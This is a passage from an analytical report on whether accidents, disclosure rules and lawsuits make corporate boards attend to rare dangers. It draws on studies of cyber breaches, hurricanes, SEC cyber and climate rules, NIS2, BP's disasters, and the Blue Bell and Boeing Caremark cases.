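Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, studied what companies did after a data breach at a peer. The unbreached companies later reported fewer material weaknesses in their internal controls. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the company's accounts could go unnoticed, such as a system that lets former employees change the records. The companies were also more likely to have a cyber security expert among their top managers. The improvement in controls appeared when Ashraf counted only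 IT-related weaknesses, and the analysis allowed for differences between companies that change over time. The size of the improvement varied with the kind of breach, the company and its board.

This is encouraging, because fewer weaknesses suggests that someone did some work, whereas a longer passage about hackers in the annual report would not. But the result does not show that harm fell, because these controls protect the financial accounts, and a company with good ones can still lose its customers' data. It also does not show that directors were the people who paid attention.

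Auditors may have drawn boards' attention to breaches at other companies. *The economic cost of cybersecurity breaches* (Haislip, Kolev and colleagues, 2019) examined 353 breaches between January 2010 and March 2018. In the year of a breach, other companies in the same industry paid higher audit fees. Their share prices also fell by about 0.13% over the three days around the announcement. That is a tiny loss for any one company, but a breached company had 33 such peers on average, worth about $3.35 billion each, so their combined loss was roughly $148 million per breach.

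Higher fees could mean that auditors only wanted compensation for a riskier client, or that they did more checking and pressed managers to fix what they found. In the second case, a company's directors might hear about the peer's breach from an auditor with a list of things to fix, rather than reading about it and raising it themselves. Who raises the problem hardly matters to the company's customers, but it does matter for an industry in which no outside professional examines safety every year, because the same accident might lead to much less improvement there.

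Studying peer breaches therefore separates the effect of attention from that of blame, but not from the effect of pressure from auditors, nervous investors or regulators who decide to look at the whole industry. Peer breaches may also give boards new information. If a breach at one retailer revealed a flaw in software that all retailers use, a well-informed board would respond even if it had been fully attentive beforehand.

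### Companies just outside the storm

Hurricanes come closer to isolating attention, because a company can be near one without learning anything about its own risk. In *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) used the 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that each caused more than $5 billion in damage on the US mainland. Hurricanes have struck the mainland about twice a year since 1850, with no trend, and Dessaint and Matray found that a strike did not make another in the same region more likely over the period they studied.

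The researchers sorted companies by the location of their headquarters. For each county that a hurricane damaged, they defined the neighbourhood as the five nearest undamaged counties, where companies had escaped by luck. They compared these companies with those in the rest of the country and dealt separately with those inside the disaster zone. The sample had 11,948 companies, excluding financial firms and utilities, with quarterly data from 1987 to 2011.

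The outcome measured was cash holdings, because managers who become more worried about a disaster tend to hold more cash, which helps a company survive a sudden loss. After a hurricane, companies in the neighbourhood raised their cash relative to distant ones. The difference peaked two quarters after the storm at about 1.2% of total assets, or roughly $15 million for an average company, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero after two years. At the peak, neighbourhood companies were also 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk in their regulatory filings, but after two years they mentioned it no more than before.

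Dessaint and Matray also compared the extra cash with the risk. A company hit by a hurricane lost about $14 million in market value on average. A neighbourhood company had about a 6% chance of being hit by a major hurricane, so its expected loss was about $0.8 million, or $1.3 million counting smaller hurricanes. Managers had set aside enough to cover the full loss, as if a strike were certain. Investors seem to have regarded the money as wasted, because an extra dollar of cash added less to the value of these companies than to that of others.

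The extra cash disappeared much faster than it should have if managers had simply learned from the near miss how likely hurricanes were. A manager who knows of 3 strikes in 50 years would put the yearly chance at 6%. Another strike the next year would raise that to 4 in 51, or 7.8%, and two quiet years would then lower it to 4 in 53, or 7.5%. That reverses only about a sixth of the increase, whereas in the data nearly all the extra cash had gone by then.

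The neighbours' sales and income did not rise, which is evidence against the hurricane having changed their business, for example by bringing them customers from the ruined area. Cash also rose at companies that were exposed to hurricanes but far from the one that struck, such as those on the East Coast when a storm hit Louisiana, and at US companies in earthquake zones after violent earthquakes abroad. These disasters could hardly have affected their local economies. If companies were holding cash until insurance prices fell back after a big storm, they should have done so after every storm, but they didn't. In an analysis that allowed for companies' age, cash rose by about 2.1 points the first time a company was in the neighbourhood of a hurricane, 1.9 points the second time and not at all from the third time on.

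The pattern fits Ocasio's attention-based view better than the competing rational-choice theory. Managers acted even though they learned nothing new about their odds from the storm, nobody blamed them for it, and regulators had no particular reason to pursue them. Publicity may also have played a part, but it is one of the ways a disaster gets people's attention, so removing its effect would remove part of what the study set out to measure.

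The result also seems to conflict with the evidence that near misses make people feel safer. People probably find it hard to remember a hurricane that ruined the next county as proof that their own precautions work, so it may be closer to Dillon's "vulnerable" near misses, which make people more careful. By the third storm, they may see a nearby hurricane as an ordinary event that the company always survives.

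Dessaint and Matray studied companies' finances, which directors may have had little to do with. Large companies reacted less, partly because they could borrow more easily and partly because they made more decisions collectively, which the researchers measured by counting the word "committee" in filings. A board's deliberations may therefore dampen a manager's alarm. That would help when the alarm is excessive, as it was here, but would be a drawback when it is the first sign that someone has understood a danger.

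No 2025 or 2026 study in this line of research repeats the test on boards, and the nearest recent work concerns investors. Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, analysed 357,649 votes by institutional shareholders on environmental proposals in the United States between 2006 and 2020. Mutual funds based where a hurricane had just struck were more likely to back such a proposal at a company that the storm had not touched. Fund managers thus react in the same way to a disaster where they are based, but the reaction affects what they ask of other companies.

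### How long the attention lasts

Other research on disasters also suggests that the effect wears off, though it is not always a mistake. Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, found that fund managers close to a disaster held fewer shares in companies from the disaster zone than distant managers did, and that this aversion declined with time and distance. They attribute it to the vividness of the event, since the nearby managers did not have better information. Faralli (2024), in *What Drives Beliefs about Climate Risks?*, found that stock analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate for up to a year and a half after they lived through extreme weather, apparently because they had gathered more information.

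| Study | What changed | How long the change lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Dessaint and Matray | Cash at companies near a hurricane | Peaked after two quarters, gone within two years |
| Faralli | Accuracy of analysts' forecasts after extreme weather | Up to a year and a half |
| Kamiya and colleagues | Bonuses as a share of chief executives' pay after a cyber attack | Lower in all three years studied |
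| *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* | IT experts on the boards of attacked companies | Small rise, larger after two or three years than after one |

The changes in the first two rows depend on people continuing to worry, and they last less than two years. In the other two rows, a board changed an arrangement that can survive after people stop worrying. A pay plan stays in force until someone revises it, and a new director usually stays for years. The table can't prove that the arrangements explain the difference, because the companies in the lower rows, unlike those in the first two, had been attacked themselves. But lasting arrangements are a plausible reason why accidents sometimes have effects that outlive the alarm. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for instance, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants.

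However, a board's arrangements can outlast its attention to the danger that prompted them. A risk committee may keep meeting four times a year while its members spend less and less effort on that danger.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) give the best-known account of organisations forgetting what they learned, in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. They built a theory from NASA's loss of two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In their theory, a serious error makes an organisation focus on safety at the expense of other goals, such as efficiency or innovation. This effect weakens with time, the organisation returns to its other goals, and its new activities lead to the next error. The two shuttle accidents were 17 years apart, which gives an idea of how long such a cycle may take, but two accidents are not enough to estimate its usual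 length.

The researchers tested the theory on companies that introduced new drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error. Those companies then applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers took as a sign of less attention to innovation. They also tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials, which the researchers took as a sign of more attention to safety. Their caution later declined. Polidoro said that "there was no single data point in our entire sample" to suggest a company can be equally good at innovation and safety.

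This forgetting can happen when employees leave, new executives arrive, managers reorganise the company, investors grow impatient, or a long spell without errors makes everyone complacent. Departures alone would limit a board's memory. If every director served 11.6 years, the recent average for those leaving S&P 500 boards, and they joined at even intervals, half of those who were on the board during an accident would be gone in just under six years.

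But the test doesn't separate the effects of attention from those of regulation. A serious error meant that a company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve a new one, or that a drug's label had to carry a new boxed warning. The last two involve a decision or requirement by the regulator. When the FDA turns down a drug, the company may need to run more trials if it still wants to sell it. So the extra testing could be compliance, and the later decline could mean only that the trials had ended. A company that has lost a drug also has less money for inventing others, which would reduce patents even if attention hadn't changed. The oscillation may well be real, since the NASA cases support it too, but the drug data would look much the same if companies had only been following the FDA's instructions.

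A later paper, *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, uses a theoretical model to explore how the cycle unfolds. It concludes that a delay in responding to one error affects how well the organisation learns in later cycles. The model assumes that organisations go through this cycle, so it can't confirm that they do.

Whether forgetting an accident does harm depends on how the company had responded to it. The managers near the hurricanes held far more cash than the risk justified, so returning to normal saved their shareholders money. Drug companies that relaxed their testing may have put patients at risk. To keep the right precautions and drop the excessive ones, a board would have to decide, while the accident is still fresh, which are worth their cost over many years, and write down why.

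Outside pressure on the board may fade even faster than the board's own concern. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun found that share returns dropped and trading jumped when companies disclosed that hackers had breached them for the first time. The reaction was short-lived, and Tosun used Google search data to help explain it. If directors act mainly because investors are watching, action may seem urgent to them only briefly.

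### Accidents that stay hidden

All the cyber studies depend on disclosed incidents. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* started with 1,374 attacks that public companies had disclosed between 2010 and 2021. Only 674 involved companies for which the researchers also had accounting data and data on directors, and dropping cases with missing information left 428.

Haislip and colleagues cite research by Amir and others (2018), who argued that companies often succeed in hiding cyberattacks. Share prices fell significantly when an outsider revealed the attack, but not when the company disclosed it. This may be because companies disclose mild attacks and keep quiet about severe ones until someone exposes them.

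This can make estimates of how boards respond too high or too low. If boards react mainly to exposure, a sample of disclosed attacks will exaggerate how much an attack by itself changes a board, because it leaves out undisclosed attacks. But some companies in the comparison group will have had undisclosed attacks too, and their boards may have quietly acted on them. The difference between the groups would then look smaller than it really is.

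Changes in detection and reporting also make harm harder to measure. Suppose a company suffers 10 attacks a year and detects and reports 40% of them, so outsiders count 4. After a bad breach its board takes security seriously, the true number falls to 8, and the company now detects and reports 60%. Outsiders count 4.8 and conclude that security has got worse. A company that became better at hiding attacks would appear to improve. In the study, companies with IT experts on the board reported fewer phishing attacks. This probably reflects better security, because hackers also took fewer records from them, but some of the difference may reflect what the companies chose to report.

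Hurricanes avoid this problem because nobody can hide one, and because the storms' paths, not the companies' choices, determined which companies were in each group. This is largely why Dessaint and Matray's evidence on attention is more convincing than the cyber evidence, even though cash reserves are a very indirect measure of whether a board discusses catastrophes.

Accidents can also remove companies from the data. Researchers can observe how a board behaves for three years after an attack only if the company still exists and files reports. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* has 18,786 observations when companies are followed for one year and 12,843 when they are followed for three. Much of that drop comes from the data ending in 2021, but a company ruined by an attack would also be missing. The evidence on how boards learn from their own accidents therefore comes from accidents that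 the company survived, most of them far smaller than the disasters that boards neglect.

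## Do rules and disclosure requirements make boards attend?

After some accidents, companies create a risk committee or revise a pay plan, and a rule could require such changes without an accident. Lawmakers have tried requiring companies to tell investors how the board oversees a risk, requiring boards to approve or review certain matters, and holding directors accountable for neglect.

A government that wants an electricity company's directors to think about wildfire could require the company to describe in its annual report how the board oversees fire risk. If the directors had never discussed the subject, the company would have to admit that or arrange a discussion before the report was due. Investors who disliked the description could complain or sell their shares. Some of the first laws on frontier AI companies also work mainly through disclosure. The government could instead require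 directors to approve the fire plan every year and read the chief engineer's report on it, which would put fire on the agenda whether or not investors cared. Or it could leave the agenda to the board and let a regulator penalise directors who neglected the danger.

### The American cyber rule

The most closely studied disclosure rule on board oversight concerns cyber security. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, adopted it in July 2023 by three votes to two, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework for Public Companies*. A company must report the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The Attorney General can delay the report if it would endanger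 national security or public safety. Each year, the company must also describe any processes it has for managing material cyber risks, how the board oversees those risks, and what part managers play.

The SEC (2023) justified the rule mainly by its value to investors. Managers may keep quiet about an incident to protect the share price, and companies that choose what to report may describe only their strongest points. The SEC expected the rule to make share prices more accurate and capital cheaper, though it could not quantify the benefit. It also noted that some companies might improve their security because they would soon have to describe it. That effect would matter for boards, but the rule doesn't require any improvement, and a company without any process can report that it has none.

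The SEC's final cybersecurity disclosure rule dropped proposed requirements for companies to report how often the board discusses cybersecurity and how it considers the subject in business strategy, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*. The number of discussions is a crude measure of attention, but outsiders would have had a yearly figure for every listed company.

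The SEC also dropped a plan to make companies name any directors with expertise in cyber security and describe that expertise. The proposed text, reproduced in Digital Directors Network's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), did not define expertise but listed signs of it, such as a degree in the subject or past work as a security officer. Under the proposal, being named would not have exposed a director to extra liability. No company would have had to appoint an expert, and an SEC official stressed that the proposal was not meant to affect who sat on boards, according to *What’s Next for Director Cyber Expertise?* (2023).

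Opponents expected companies to treat the proposal in practice as a requirement to add an expert, and worried that there were too few qualified people. The petitioners who asked the SEC in July 2025 to restore it also thought that most companies would have added an expert, and wanted them to. They credit a similar disclosure rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 with bringing financial experts onto boards. If they are right, disclosure can change a board even when no investor acts on the information.

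The SEC dropped the plan on the grounds that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee managers well without specialist knowledge. The National Association of Corporate Directors agreed, arguing in its comment letter that an expert "cannot make up for poor oversight processes" (quoted in IR Impact's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element*, 2023). Both sides had interests at stake, since the association represents sitting directors and the petitioners include companies that sell cyber security products. In the interviews behind *Inexpert Supervision*, non-expert directors' efforts were mostly symbolic, which gives the petitioners some support.

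### What companies wrote

Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, studied the new cyber section in 3,440 annual reports filed in 2024, the first year companies had to write one. The average section was 739 words long, and specific details such as names, dates and numbers made up 5% of its words. A language model could cut 59% of the words when summarising it, compared with 79% in an earlier study of the section where managers discuss the company's results.

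The rule led companies to write new text, not just move old material. The median company's existing section on risks contained 25 sentences about cyber security in 2023 and 26 in 2024, and the new section added 29. Board oversight accounted for about 1% of the cyber sentences in the old section and 20% of those in the new one, or roughly six sentences per company. But the rule requires companies to write about board oversight, so those sentences can't show whether directors spent more time on cyber security.

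Companies that have suffered an attack are more likely to give a committee the duty of overseeing risk, so if the quality of a report reflected the board's attention, we would expect these companies to write differently. Haapamäki and Sihvonen found no link between any of their three measures and either past incidents or known weaknesses in a company's IT controls. Larger and more profitable companies wrote longer and more specific sections, as did companies with a risk committee. Companies also tended to match their closest competitors in length and detail. Those whose annual reports used more litigation language wrote less and gave fewer details. All the company characteristics together explained only 16% to 18% of the variation, leaving much to the discretion of whoever drafted the text.

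When companies could choose what to report, past breaches were among the best predictors of what they wrote about cyber security. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that the rule has since set a minimum, so that companies with no history of attacks now describe their oversight too. These companies may have caught up with those that learned from experience, but they may equally be using standard wording from lawyers.

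A disclosure requirement can also make warnings less useful by leading every company to issue them. Earlier research reviewed by Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that few companies mentioned cyber risk before the SEC issued guidance in 2011, and those that did were more likely to suffer an incident later. This link weakened once most companies mentioned the risk. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies print a warning, and 20 of them later suffer a breach, as do 18 of the other 900. An investor who sees a warning should estimate a 20% chance of a breach, compared with an average of about 4% across all the companies. If all 1,000 print the warning, the investor's estimate returns to about 4%.

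### Two explanations for the silence

Investors and analysts hardly responded to the new sections. Haapamäki and Sihvonen measured share prices and trading over three days for 1,204 reports that were not filed at the same time as an earnings announcement. Prices did not move more, and trading was not heavier, when the cyber section was longer, more specific or less repetitive. The test compares companies with one another, so it would miss a reaction that was the same for all of them.

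Two further tests looked for attention more directly. The first used 345 companies that had discussed cyber security on calls with analysts, and compared US companies with foreign ones that the rule did not cover. Discussion did not increase significantly more at the US companies. The second compared downloads of 760 amended annual reports and found no extra interest in the 11 that added a missing cyber section. With so few of these, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

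One explanation is that the sections are uninformative. Four industry experts interviewed for the study thought companies wrote them mainly to comply. They blamed fear of lawsuits and the sensitivity of the information. The other explanation is that investors already knew what mattered, because companies must report serious incidents within days. The annual section would then confirm earlier news and hold managers to account without moving the share price. Haapamäki and Sihvonen think the results fit this second explanation, but they can't rule out the first. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions from one year of data.

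Under either explanation, if few investors react to a description of oversight, few will press the board to improve it. Any effect on boards must then come mostly from preparing the report, when someone has to ask what the directors do. The experts saw better internal documentation and accountability as a benefit of this work. According to Security Magazine's *6 months of SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules*, the security chief of a very large US company thought the rule was making boards more aware and engaged.

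These are the opinions of a handful of people close to the subject, and boards were changing before the rule. The accounting firm EY found that 81% of Fortune 100 companies gave oversight of cyber security to the audit committee in 2023, up from 61% in 2018. A researcher who compared boards in 2018 and 2025 would need to show that the rule had sped up this trend.

A careful board may also write a vague report. Haapamäki and Sihvonen argue that saying little can be a sensible security decision, because a precise description of a company's defences may help hackers get through them. The SEC removed technical details from its proposal because of this concern. But it also cited a study that found no significant link between how specific a company's cyber disclosures were and whether the company later suffered an incident. In another study, companies that wrote about their processes were less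 likely to announce a breach later than those that used general language. The SEC cautioned that these findings might not hold once every company had to report on the same topics.

The security argument against disclosure is much weaker for board oversight than for technical defences, because a hacker gains little from learning that directors discussed cyber security four times last year. It doesn't apply at all to dangers without an adversary, since describing how the electricity company's directors oversee fire risk doesn't make a fire more likely.

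### When the report contains a number

Mandatory disclosure has a better record where companies must publish a figure. Since 2013, British listed companies have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in the directors' report, which the board must approve. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared these companies with others in Europe. They could measure emissions before and after the rule without relying on annual reports, because plants in the EU's emissions trading scheme already had to report verified emissions. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in gross margins.

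The study is unusually good evidence that disclosure can reduce harm rather than only lengthen reports. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price in 2013, which complicates the result, but it applied only to electricity generation. The study doesn't show whether directors were responsible for the cuts. Managers might have made them to avoid presenting an embarrassing figure.

A study of American mines comes closer to testing attention itself. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia in 2010, Congress required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their reports to the SEC. Investors and directors could already look up those records on the mine regulator's website. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that safety violations and injuries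 fell at these owners' mines relative to mines whose owners did not have to report. Output per worker also fell, which suggests that the safety improvements reduced productivity.

The result fits Ocasio's attention-based view, since moving a public record from one document to another would have changed nothing if directors and investors weighed every available fact. The result may not carry over fully to rare catastrophes, because injuries happen often enough to count, and the count can rise from one year to the next. A description of how the board oversees a risk can stay the same for a decade while the risk doubles. The electricity company could report the number of overdue line inspections, which would give its directors a similar figure to watch, though managers might then neglect whatever they did not have to count.

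The SEC adopted its own climate rule in March 2024, but the rule never had effects to study. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026) lists greenhouse gas emissions, the management of climate risks and the financial effects of severe weather among the topics it would have covered. Companies would also have had to describe how their boards oversaw climate risks. The SEC suspended the rule within weeks while a court considered nine lawsuits against it, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC formally proposes rescinding Biden-era climate disclosure rule*. It stopped defending the rule in March 2025 and on 29 May 2026 proposed to abolish it.

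Managers of public pension funds objected, telling the SEC that they could not always get this information in other ways (Chemnick 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). The SEC does not appear to have held a final vote on the proposal by early December 2026, but companies have no duty to comply in the meantime. Rescinding the rules would not end all climate disclosure, since companies must still report whatever is material under the general disclosure rules (Venable 2026, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*).

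### Requiring directors to act

New York State has gone further than the SEC with the banks, insurers and other financial companies that it licenses. Its Department of Financial Services introduced cyber security regulations in 2017 and strengthened them in November 2023. The board, or an equivalent body, must now understand enough about cyber security to oversee it, with help from advisers if necessary. It must regularly review reports from managers and confirm that they have given the security programme enough resources. The chief information security officer must report to the board in writing at least once a year, and promptly when something serious happens. An earlier draft would have required directors to have expertise or expert advisers, but the department softened this to "sufficient understanding", much as the SEC had retreated from its own proposal.

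The duty to confirm resources is probably the most demanding of these. A director can listen to a report without forming a view, but confirming that the budget is adequate means taking a position that may look foolish after a breach. In Ocasio's terms, the duty makes the board consider an answer as well as an issue. The regulations also require the company's most senior executive and its security chief to sign a statement each year, either certifying that the company complied in all material respects or admitting where it did not.

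The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, combines required action with personal consequences. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Article 20 requires member states to ensure that an organisation's "management bodies" approve its cyber security measures, oversee how staff carry them out and can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules. Members of these bodies must also take training. For the most important organisations, authorities can seek a temporary ban on a chief executive if other measures have failed.

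Whether Article 20 covers the directors who oversee management depends on the country. German companies have an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that monitors it, and Germany's version of the law places the duties on the executives. The law may make executives more careful there without giving the supervisory board any new reason to ask about cyber security.

There is little evidence yet on whether either set of rules works. New York's duties for boards took effect in November 2024. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them that they had not finished. NIS2 will be harder to study than the American rule because, as Haapamäki and Sihvonen point out, the documentation it requires is not public. The number of reported breaches could be misleading in the early years, since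 both sets of rules also require organisations to report incidents.

A duty to review something guarantees that it will be on the board's agenda, but not that directors will take an interest in it. The British directors who rushed through the risk register each quarter were meeting a similar expectation. Boards could come to rush through the approval of a cyber security programme in the same way, although directors who might be held personally accountable for the approval have more reason to read the papers.

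### Refineries and drilling rigs

Guidance on what boards should look at has a longer history in industrial safety. Specialists distinguish personal safety, which concerns injuries such as falls, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and releases of dangerous substances. A site can have very few falls in the year before an explosion. In 2012 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Corporate Governance for Process Safety*, voluntary guidance for the leaders of high-hazard companies. It covers leadership and culture, risk awareness, information, competence and action, and includes questions leaders can use to assess themselves. Directors following it would ask what the worst possible accident at a site is and what information would show that it was becoming more likely.

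The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows what can happen when the information is about the wrong kind of safety. On 20 April 2010, BP's exploratory oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on Transocean's drilling rig. Executives from both companies were visiting that day and had praised the crew for seven years without an injury that cost working time. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded in its 2016 report that the companies had focused on measures of personal safety at the expense of indicators of a major accident. It argued that boards should oversee major hazards directly.

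BP's directors had already received similar advice after an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP appoint a non-executive director with expertise in refineries and process safety. A separate panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, recommended an independent expert who would report to the board on safety at BP's American refineries. BP appointed the expert in 2007, but the 2010 disaster happened in offshore drilling, which was outside the expert's remit.

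One company's experience isn't enough to conclude that such arrangements fail, and nobody knows how many refinery accidents the expert's work prevented. But this case shows a weakness in rules that investigators write after a disaster, which tend to direct the board's attention to the place where the disaster happened. A rule covering major hazards in general would have included the rig, but it would also have been easier to satisfy with a general paragraph.

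### Enforcement in late 2026

Unenforced rules may still affect cautious companies, but their effect probably weakens as directors see that violations go unpunished. New York's regulator was already imposing fines before the 2023 changes. The cruise operator Carnival, which sold insurance in the state, agreed in 2022 to pay $5 million over weak access controls, a late report of an incident and inaccurate compliance statements. Regulators can verify such failings from records, but proving that directors reviewed a report without thinking about it is much harder. Personal liability under NIS2 remains largely untested, partly because many countries adopted the directive late.

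The SEC's cyber rule is still in force. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) reported in January that lawyers still expected the SEC to scrutinise companies' cyber security disclosures, although its chairman, Paul Atkins, had turned it away from climate. However, in November 2025 the SEC dropped what remained of its most prominent cyber case, after a judge had dismissed most of the claims in 2024. The SEC had sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's defences. The case concerned statements made before the 2023 rule, so it did not test the new duties, but its outcome probably made companies less afraid of being sued over similar statements.

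The rule may not last in its present form. In April 2026, according to the legal blog Free Writings, five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to withdraw both parts of it, or at least to narrow them. They argued that the annual sections had converged on similar boilerplate, which gave investors no useful information but still created security risks, and that no other single risk had such a requirement. They also argued that four days is too short a deadline when an attack may still be under way. The associations represent companies that bear the cost of the rule, but their complaint about boilerplate is consistent with the copying that Haapamäki and Sihvonen found.

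SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying the annual section, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. The SEC planned to propose wider changes to company disclosures in the autumn, and Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* listed cyber security as a possible topic. No such proposal seems to have appeared by early December.

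When the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish the climate rule, Atkins said that disclosure obligations should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". A regulator who holds that view could see a change in directors' behavior as a reason against the disclosure rule that caused it.

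## Does the threat of lawsuits make directors attend?

If directors neglect a danger and the neglect costs the company money, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf without waiting for a regulator to act. The law of the state where a company is registered governs these suits, and most large American companies are registered in Delaware. Judges in its Court of Chancery decide business disputes without a jury and explain their decisions in long written opinions, which lawyers use to advise boards. One opinion describes Boeing's board before the company reformed it, and another describes the reformed board. Comparing them gives some idea of what a lawsuit can change.

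### The Caremark standard

Lawyers call a suit of this kind a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case involving a health-care company. Morgan Zurn, the judge in both Boeing cases, explained in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) that directors can become liable in two ways. They may have "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting risks to the board, or they may have set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring a warning that reached them (a "red flag"). At the electricity company, directors might be liable in the first way if they had never arranged to hear about fallen lines, and in the second if they learned that crews were forging inspection records and did nothing.

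In either case the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, isn't enough. If the electricity company's directors set up a fire committee, read its reports and chose a bad plan in good faith, they would not be liable under Caremark, no matter how many houses burned.

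Judges keep the standard this lenient partly because they distrust hindsight, since almost any precaution that directors turned down looks like an obvious mistake after a disaster. In the second Boeing opinion, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) quoted an earlier ruling that a court can almost never work out afterwards whether directors evaluated a business risk properly.

Shareholders also face a procedural hurdle. The claim belongs to the company, so its board would normally decide whether to sue. To take over the claim, shareholders must show that the board could not decide this impartially, usually because most of the directors would probably be liable themselves. They must show this with specific facts, before they can question any witnesses. Their main source of facts is the company's books and records, which they have a legal right to inspect. In the first Boeing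 case, an inspection produced more than 44,100 documents.

Zurn noted that if such a search turns up no reassuring record, a judge may reasonably infer that none exists. An unrecorded safety discussion therefore does little to protect directors later. Company lawyers who recommend concise minutes have to weigh that advice against this rule.

William Allen, the judge in the 1996 case, called a Caremark claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Yim, Cohen and Weiden write in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that judges have historically dismissed almost all of these claims before trial.

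### Listeria in the ice cream

The claims became easier to bring in 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided Marchand v. Barnhill. Three people had died in a listeria outbreak traced to Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, and a shareholder named Jack Marchand sued its leaders. The court considered food safety "essential and mission critical" to the company, and held that a board must oversee such a risk more rigorously than others. Zurn listed the failings that the court had found in the complaint:

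- No board committee dealt with food safety.
- No process required managers to keep the board informed about it.
- The board had no schedule for considering it, such as once a quarter.
- Managers received warnings in the period before the deaths, but the minutes did not show that they passed these on.
- Managers gave the directors favourable information and left out important reports that painted a different picture.
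- The minutes contained no sign of regular discussion.

All of these concern whether a warning could have reached the directors, not how clean the factories were, and a judge can check that by reading the company's papers. The list also resembles what Ocasio means by the channels that distribute attention in a firm. The court gave Blue Bell little credit for nominally complying with food regulations, because managers normally deal with routine regulatory requirements and the board may never hear of them.

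Marchand's own case took much longer. A $60 million settlement of a related suit in 2020 did not end it, Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025) reported, and by then his estate had taken over the claim. It went to trial in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) reported that the company's former chief executive testified about monthly board meetings with detailed minutes. The judge, Nathan Cook, pressed the company's leaders on what they had known about the danger and when, and seemed to focus on the US Army's earlier complaints about sanitation, Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns* (2026) reported. After the trial ended in March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) judged that the directors would very probably win, though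 their testimony had raised doubts about how the company monitored warnings.

About eleven years passed between the outbreak and the trial, roughly as long as S&P 500 directors have typically served when they leave their boards. A director who neglects a danger today could therefore have retired long before a judge hears evidence about it. If these suits affect boards, they must do so mainly through what directors and their lawyers expect to happen.

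### Boeing before the crashes

The facts in both Boeing opinions come from the shareholders' complaints and the company records they obtained, and no witness has testified about them at trial. At this stage a judge accepts specific allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour, so the 2021 account may be harsher on the directors than the findings of a full trial would have been.

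Between 2011 and August 2019, Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee covered risk in general, but it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the plane's development until regulators grounded it. A director who retired in 2011 said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Several airlines that flew Boeing's planes, including Southwest and Delta, had board-level safety committees. Boeing's directors did hear presentations on workplace safety, which the companies on the Deepwater Horizon had also measured.

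The board approved the 737 MAX, an existing model with larger engines, in August 2011 as a quick way to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus. Three people who were at the meeting said that no director asked how the change would affect safety. Directors asked about engine options, the schedule and penalties in customers' contracts.

The new engines tended to push the plane's nose up, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed it down. The software relied on a single sensor, and a false reading could make it push the nose down when nothing was wrong. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the plane was vulnerable to this kind of failure. In 2018 a manager at the factory wrote that he would hesitate to put his family on a Boeing airplane. Some of the employees' complaints reached senior managers, but none reached the board.

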